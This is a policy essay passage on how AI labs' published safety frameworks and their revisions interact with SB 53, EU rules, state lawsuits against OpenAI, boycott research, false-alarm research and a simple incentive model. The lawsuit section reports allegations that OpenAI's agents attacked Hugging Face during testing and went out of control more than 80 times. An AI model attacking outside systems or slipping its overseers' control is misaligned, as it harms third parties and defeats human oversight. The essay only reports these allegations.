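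However, the main reader of these changelogs is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Companies must give it access to the unredacted framework and its updates within five business days of confirming them. Under Measure 10.2, they have to publish a summarised version, with sensitive material removed, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the most serious risks. A company could therefore explain a change fully to the AI Office while its users saw a summary or nothing.

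Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's SB 53, including the duty to justify material changes, and postponed its start to 2027.

| Rules | Who must comply | Deadline for explaining a change | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 30 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
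| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and make the most capable general-purpose models | Changelog with each update; AI Office access within five business days | None under the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In use; the Commission's power to fine was due to start in August 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 30 days, as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

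The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on changelogs.

The state laws also depend on federal politics. The California Attorney General wrote to congressional leaders in 2025 opposing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Congress rejected the ban that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. A federal law that overrode only AI statutes might still leave states free to use their ordinary consumer-protection laws, the ones they have used most visibly against OpenAI.

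### How a safety statement becomes a legal claim

Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to deceive their customers, even where no special rule exists for AI. The Federal Trade Commission applied this principle to AI companies in 2024, when it warned them about quietly changing their terms. In 2004 it had brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. The principle applies well to terms of service but less well to safety frameworks, because the commission would have to show that a framework's statements mattered to consumers, and few people read about danger thresholds before choosing a chatbot.

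The states have concentrated on statements that ordinary users might see. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports that this was the first such suit by a state and that the complaint opens with a picture of a company blog post about working with experts to reduce risks to users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* adds that Florida relies on OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and on LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections".

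The complaint also shows why published statements are attractive to a prosecutor. The Florida Attorney General makes the allegations about the defendants' public statements "upon personal knowledge", and all other allegations only "upon information and belief". Anyone can read what OpenAI wrote, but evidence of what it did has to come from witnesses, leaks or documents that the company hands over. Florida must still prove that the statements were misleading, which requires proving a good deal about the conduct behind them.

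Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. They also object to the age rating OpenAI chose for its app and to its failure to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They further allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

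Many readers would not have learned from the headlines how central published statements were to the case. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the rogue agents first, although its full headline also mentioned deceived adults. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentioned only the risks. Both articles explain the deception claim further down. The emphasis is understandable because the alleged harms include suicide and violence, but it obscures the part of the case that most affects how AI companies write.

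Xinhua reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and that some also want limits on self-improving models. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing could help the company argue that its current claims are true, but it would not settle whether its earlier claims were. The case could also be expensive for OpenAI, since Meta agreed that same month to an $18 billion settlement of claims that nearly every state had brought over its social media platforms.

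California's own suit, filed in November after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, comes closest to addressing safety frameworks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that these statements were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

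California accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The headline and subheading of ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) mention the alleged danger but not the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

The cover of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, even though SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. The unfair-competition law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices generally, so the state does not have to fit every statement into SB 53's definitions. Courts have not yet settled how much SB 53 adds.

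Investors can also sue publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Under the main US rule on securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. They have no claim if the share price falls after a mistaken headline, unless the company's own words were misleading.

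SEC Rule 10b-5 gives companies little reason to announce that they have deleted a safety promise. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A listed company that quietly removed a safety promise might therefore avoid this kind of claim, as long as it stopped repeating the promise to investors.

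### Does liability make companies vaguer?

It is legally safer for a company to say that it cares deeply about safety than to give numbers, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague language. US courts often treat broad corporate ideals as "puffery", talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on Hewlett-Packard's code of conduct, which it considered aspirational, although the chief executive had broken the code. By contrast, in 2024 two investment firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI in particular ways.

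SB 53 gives companies another reason to publish less detail. It requires them to follow the frameworks they publish, so a detailed framework gives the state more ways to find a breach. Anthropic's compliance framework is reportedly much thinner than its voluntary policy, which is what this incentive would produce. The voluntary policy describes Anthropic's published safety goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic added that wording less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the rewrite to competition, and nothing shows that the law caused it.

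Some frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that by December 2025, xAI's framework listed measures that it "may utilize", and Google DeepMind would "aim to share information" with governments about certain dangerous models. Meta wrote more firmly that it "will stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. All three companies faced the same prospect of regulation, so legal risk can't be the only explanation for their wording.

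Vague wording also protects a company less than its lawyers might hope. Florida cited OpenAI's general claim about its mission as well as the specific promise to parents. A judge may dismiss the general claim as puffery, but courts applying consumer law often consider the overall impression a company creates, and repeated vague assurances can add up to a misleading one. SB 53 gives companies a better defence than vagueness, because its ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company using that defence would want a record of what it knew when it wrote the statement, and keeping one might make its writers more careful.

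Liability for broken promises probably pushes companies towards fewer and softer promises, while a duty to explain changes pushes them the other way. A company can avoid that liability by promising nothing, but under SB 53 failing to justify a change would itself be a violation. However, the law sets no standard for how detailed the justification must be, so a company could try to satisfy it with a sentence as empty as "we updated our policies to make them clearer".

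## Whether misreading adds to pressure or wears it away

California gives a large AI developer 30 days to justify a change to its safety framework, and a state's lawsuit can take years. Public alarm can reach a company within hours, though some of it rests on misreadings. That alarm may still be useful, because it takes almost no effort to raise and companies fear it. But the misreadings may do lasting damage by giving companies an excuse to dismiss their critics and a reason to promise less. Researchers have studied parts of this problem in Congress, consumer boycotts and disaster warnings. These studies weren't about AI labs, and some of their findings apply to labs better than others.

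### Oversight by fire alarm

The best-known defence of alarms that are easy to raise comes from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), whose *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* challenged the view that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, according to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, then waits for complaints.

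McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms, since other people then do most of the watching. Student notes on the article, Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, give a further reason: laws often state their goals so vaguely that Congress can't easily recognise a violation until somebody complains.

Public alarm over an AI lab's policy change can be useful even when it is wrong about what changed, provided a competent reader responds to it. Watchdogs check these policies routinely, but a scare sends many more people to read them. Zoom rewrote its terms on AI only after an outcry, and after the false rumour about ChatGPT's medical advice, lawyers raised a better question, about liability.

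Later research is less confident about the people who raise the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review work by the economist Canice Prendergast on biased complaints. Students complain to a professor about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one, and people who deal with a government office do the same. Cameron and Gordon also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem in the courts. An appeals judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling, but a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court stops paying attention.

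Their own analysis, which concerns elections, concludes that voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's warnings about an incumbent, but only if checking them takes almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the warning "fake", and voters will often disregard it. By this standard, a good warning about a policy change would include a redline rather than just a screenshot of one paragraph.

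The comparison with Congress holds better for noticing a problem than for fixing it. Congress can cut an agency's budget or rewrite the law once it learns of a problem, while a chatbot's users can only complain or leave. Congress also decides what information outsiders may demand from an agency, whereas a lab mostly decides for itself what to publish.

Cameron and Gordon also warn that when voters can see what politicians do but not the results, politicians may choose popular measures they know are useless. The same danger seems to apply to labs. The public can easily read a lab's policy but can't easily see its conduct, so a frightened lab may add a popular sentence to the policy without changing what it does.

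### What boycotts win

Alarm is useful only if companies respond to it, and the best evidence that they do comes from boycotts. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) analyses 177 of the 189 targets of 133 boycotts of listed companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. On the day a boycott was announced and the day after, the target's share price fell on average 0.46% below its expected level. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches.

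Press coverage seems to matter more than lost customers. King told the Institute for Policy Research, in *Do Boycotts Work?*, that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". King's earlier study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received heavy media attention. In the 2011 data, the damage also grew as coverage built up. King's model predicted that another day of newspaper coverage would accompany a 0.37% rise in the share price for a boycott with average earlier coverage, but a 2.77% fall for the most heavily covered boycotts.

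OpenAI's experience in March 2026 fits this pattern. It published new wording while its Pentagon contract was still in the news, even though its daily US users had barely fallen from the week before.

A success rate of one in four probably overstates how often boycotts succeed. King found boycotts by searching five national newspapers, so the sample leaves out those the papers didn't cover. Most complaints about a lab's terms would fall into that group. King's models also don't measure whether the boycotters had their facts right, so they show that publicity can hurt a company, but not whether mistaken publicity hurts it as much as accurate publicity, or for as long.

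A company can also respond without conceding anything. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for advertising during television programmes the group considered indecent. King reports that after two months the company took out newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television". In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that targeted companies made significantly more public statements about their good values and good works. McDonnell and King interpret these statements as a way to dilute bad coverage. An AI lab can do the same with a blog post about its commitment to safety. This is easier when the scare is based on a misreading, because the lab has no actual decision to reverse.

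### False alarms and tired audiences

People who worry about false alarms usually expect a cry-wolf effect, in which an audience that has heard too many ignores the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good test, because about three-quarters of those issued in the US are false.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with weather records. The share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

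Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, reached a different result. They questioned people within a month of a storm and found that the county's false-alarm record did help predict who had acted. They note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. But they also cite work by Simmons and Sutter, who found that a high rate of false alarms in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%.

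Both surveys found that people are bad at tracking false alarms. A county's actual false alarm record did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Trainor and colleagues also found that people define a false alarm in very different ways, and some include a tornado that struck but changed direction. The public may be just as unreliable in judging news about AI policies and fail to distinguish an overstated report of a real change from a baseless rumour.

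Surveys can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that differs between places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, therefore ran an online experiment with people in the UK. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, saw a forecast and decided how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some received forecasts that would produce a false alarm 47% of the time, compared with 14% for the accurate forecasts. People with the worse forecasts paid less for protection when a warning came. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast, and people still paid more when that probability was higher.

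The wartime evidence is more worrying. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people reacted to more than 3,000 alerts. People took shelter quickly at first but responded less over time, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. The researchers estimate that continued responsiveness would have prevented another 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later periods. If the number of warnings alone can tire people, a long run of accurate criticism could tire the public too, even if every misreading were corrected.

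Missing a real danger can be worse than raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that people later considered the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no eruption followed, while failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. Watchdogs that raise an honest false alarm about a lab may likewise be judged less harshly than those that miss a real problem.

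Several differences limit how far these studies apply to labs. Someone who ignores a tornado warning may die, while someone who ignores a story about terms of service loses nothing that day, so people could tire of policy scares sooner. Tornado warnings also come from one official source, but policy scares come from many, so a false post by a news account on X need not damage the Midas Project's credibility unless the public treats all critics of AI labs as a single group. Finally, people know by evening whether a tornado arrived, but they may argue for months over whether a clause permits AI training.

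Fatigue among professionals may be the greater danger, because they notice who has wasted their time. *A Market Solution to False Alarms* reports that 94% to 99% of burglar alarms are false and attributes slow police response in large cities to this. It proposes that police respond only to verified alarms. A reporter or a regulator's lawyer who has looked into several unfounded rumours about chatbots may informally adopt a similar rule. That would help critics who bring documents and hurt those with a sound suspicion but no proof.

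A company may answer the mistaken part of a complaint and ignore the rest, as Google did over Gmail. The danger that a company will use an old false alarm to dismiss a new complaint is less clear, since none of the documented cases shows this happening.

### A simple model

Some simple algebra shows when more alarm helps. Suppose that a company can solve a problem either with a harmful change to its policy or with a harmless one. Let *h* be the probability that the harmful change draws an outcry, *f* the probability that the harmless change does, and *C* the cost of an outcry to the company. The harmful change then has an expected cost of *hC*, and the harmless one *fC*. The difference is the company's incentive to prefer the harmless change:

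(*h* − *f*)*C*

The incentive depends on the gap between the probabilities, so a more vocal public does not necessarily improve it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Scenario | *h* | *f* | *C* | Expected cost of harmful change | Expected cost of harmless change | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
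| More alarm of every kind | 0.7 | 0.5 | $10 million | $7 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| More careful readers | 0.7 | 0.1 | $10 million | $7 million | $1 million | $6 million |

When people become more alarmed about everything, *h* and *f* both rise by 0.3 and the gap between them stays at 0.2. The company faces more pressure over any change but has no more reason than before to choose the harmless one. Careful readers raise *h* by finding harmful clauses that others missed, and lower *f* by explaining early that a harmless clause is harmless. In the example, this triples the company's incentive to choose the harmless change.

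The gap can also be negative. If a harmful change is in a dull clause and a harmless one is in a vivid clause, *h* might be 0.2 and *f* 0.4, and the company would save $2 million on average by choosing the harmful change. Anthropic's October 2026 update looked somewhat like this, since the cruelty rule caused an outcry and voter targeting drew almost no comment. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic made both changes together and people disagree about whether either is harmful.

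A high *f* also discourages companies from correcting or publishing policies. Suppose a company values correcting a confusing paragraph at $3 million. At the starting point, the expected cost of an outcry is $2 million, so the company makes the correction. With more alarm of every kind, the expected cost is $5 million, and the company leaves the paragraph alone. A company that has not yet published a policy, and expects to make five harmless revisions if it does, would face $25 million in expected outcry costs instead of $10 million. It can avoid that cost by publishing nothing.

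In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast uses the Los Angeles police to illustrate a related problem, which is that officials under outside monitoring can become "excessively worried about the prospect of an investigation". Police officers can't avoid the public altogether, and a lab can't avoid publishing a framework where the law requires one, but both can do less of whatever draws complaints.

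The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions favour the noisier public:

- A company may also choose to change nothing. Suppose a harmful change is worth $5 million to it. At the starting point it would make the change, because the expected outcry costs only $4 million. With more alarm of every kind, the outcry costs $7 million and the company drops the idea. Indiscriminate alarm therefore does deter harmful changes, but it deters useful ones as well.
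- The model gives every outcry the same cost. If a quick denial holds the cost of a mistaken outcry to $2 million, then even with *h* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.5 the incentive is $6 million (0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 2).
- Fatigue may lower *C* over time. If more alarm of every kind eventually reduced the cost of an outcry from $10 million to $6 million, the incentive would fall from $2 million to $1.2 million.
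- A company can influence both probabilities. It can lower *h* by hiding a harmful change, and lower *f* by explaining a harmless one.
- A rumour about a change that never happened costs the company the same whichever option it picks, so it does not affect the choice between them.
- A mistaken outcry can still win something for users, as Adobe's customers found when they got a written pledge.

Nobody has measured *h* or *f* for AI labs. Doing so would require a list of all policy changes over some period, including unnoticed ones, and a judgement about which were harmful.

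### Whether critics discourage promises

The model's prediction about silence has a parallel in environmental policy. Some companies set climate goals but deliberately keep quiet about them, which critics call greenhushing. Some do this partly because they fear campaigners will accuse them of greenwashing (exaggerating their environmental record), and silence also spares them public embarrassment if they miss a goal.

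The parallel with climate goals is imperfect. A company may hide a climate goal for other reasons, such as hostility from politicians who oppose such goals. It is also hard for researchers to tell how common this secrecy is, because they depend on companies to admit to it. A factory's emissions can fall whether or not its owner advertises the target, while much of the value of a safety framework comes from letting outsiders check it. The public would therefore lose more if a lab kept its danger thresholds private than if a manufacturer kept quiet about a climate goal.

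McDonnell and King's boycott research seems to contradict the prediction, since it found that companies under attack made more public claims. Both could be right if pressure affects some kinds of statement differently from others. A company can safely claim to have good values because the claim is hard to disprove, but promising to stop training at a given threshold is risky because anyone can see when the company deletes the promise. Labs under constant attack might therefore publish more about their values and fewer commitments that anyone could check.

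Defenders of the labs can argue that punishing revisions discourages promises. A lab that weakens a strong commitment gets headlines about a broken pledge, while a lab that never made the commitment gets none. Other companies will notice this and promise less. King's data lend the argument some support. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s most-admired list suffered less in the stock market when a boycott began, but received further press coverage at 4.4 times the rate of unranked companies. King concludes that the media hold such firms to a higher standard, and a lab that presents itself as unusually careful should expect the same treatment.

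The argument is sound for harmless revisions but much weaker for real retreats. A promise is informative only if the company loses something by breaking or deleting it. If critics had accepted Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause as a reasonable response to competition, other labs would have learned that they could make and drop such commitments without consequence. In the model's terms, critics should keep *h* high and bring *f* down by objecting when a company weakens a rule, but not when it corrects a test or moves a paragraph.

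Critics can also reduce the advantage of silence directly by being equally hard on companies that promise nothing. The Midas Project did this when its Seoul Tracker gave six companies an F. But a low grade on a tracker attracts far less attention than a broken pledge, so for now the company with the better record probably still gets more of the criticism.

### The companies' share of the blame

Companies cause some of the misreading, though people who think it does harm tend to blame the public. Adobe admitted that its terms had contributed to misreading, and Malwarebytes said the same about Google's Gmail settings. Anthropic had called its safety framework a public commitment. A lab that gains trust because people read its promises generously has little right to complain when they hold it to that reading.

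This answers much, but not all, of the complaint about unfair outcries. Clear drafting doesn't always prevent a bad headline, as Anthropic found with its cruelty rule, and a company's past vagueness doesn't make a new accusation true. Whoever is at fault, readers who wrongly believe a company trains AI on their email may spend an evening changing settings that make no difference.

Limited attention is a harder problem for supporters of rough alarm. Reporters have limited time, and readers will follow only so many stories about AI policies. While the press covers a vivid but minor clause, the rest of the document goes unread, so a misreading can do harm even if the company ignores it and nobody tires of the alarm. The defence that alarm brings in expert readers works only when those experts read the whole document and somebody reports what they find.

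A redline and a plain list of weakened promises would help with both problems by letting a reporter dismiss a false alarm in minutes and quickly find a harmful change. A company therefore has good reason to publish both documents if its changes are mostly harmless, and to withhold them if it plans a harmful one.
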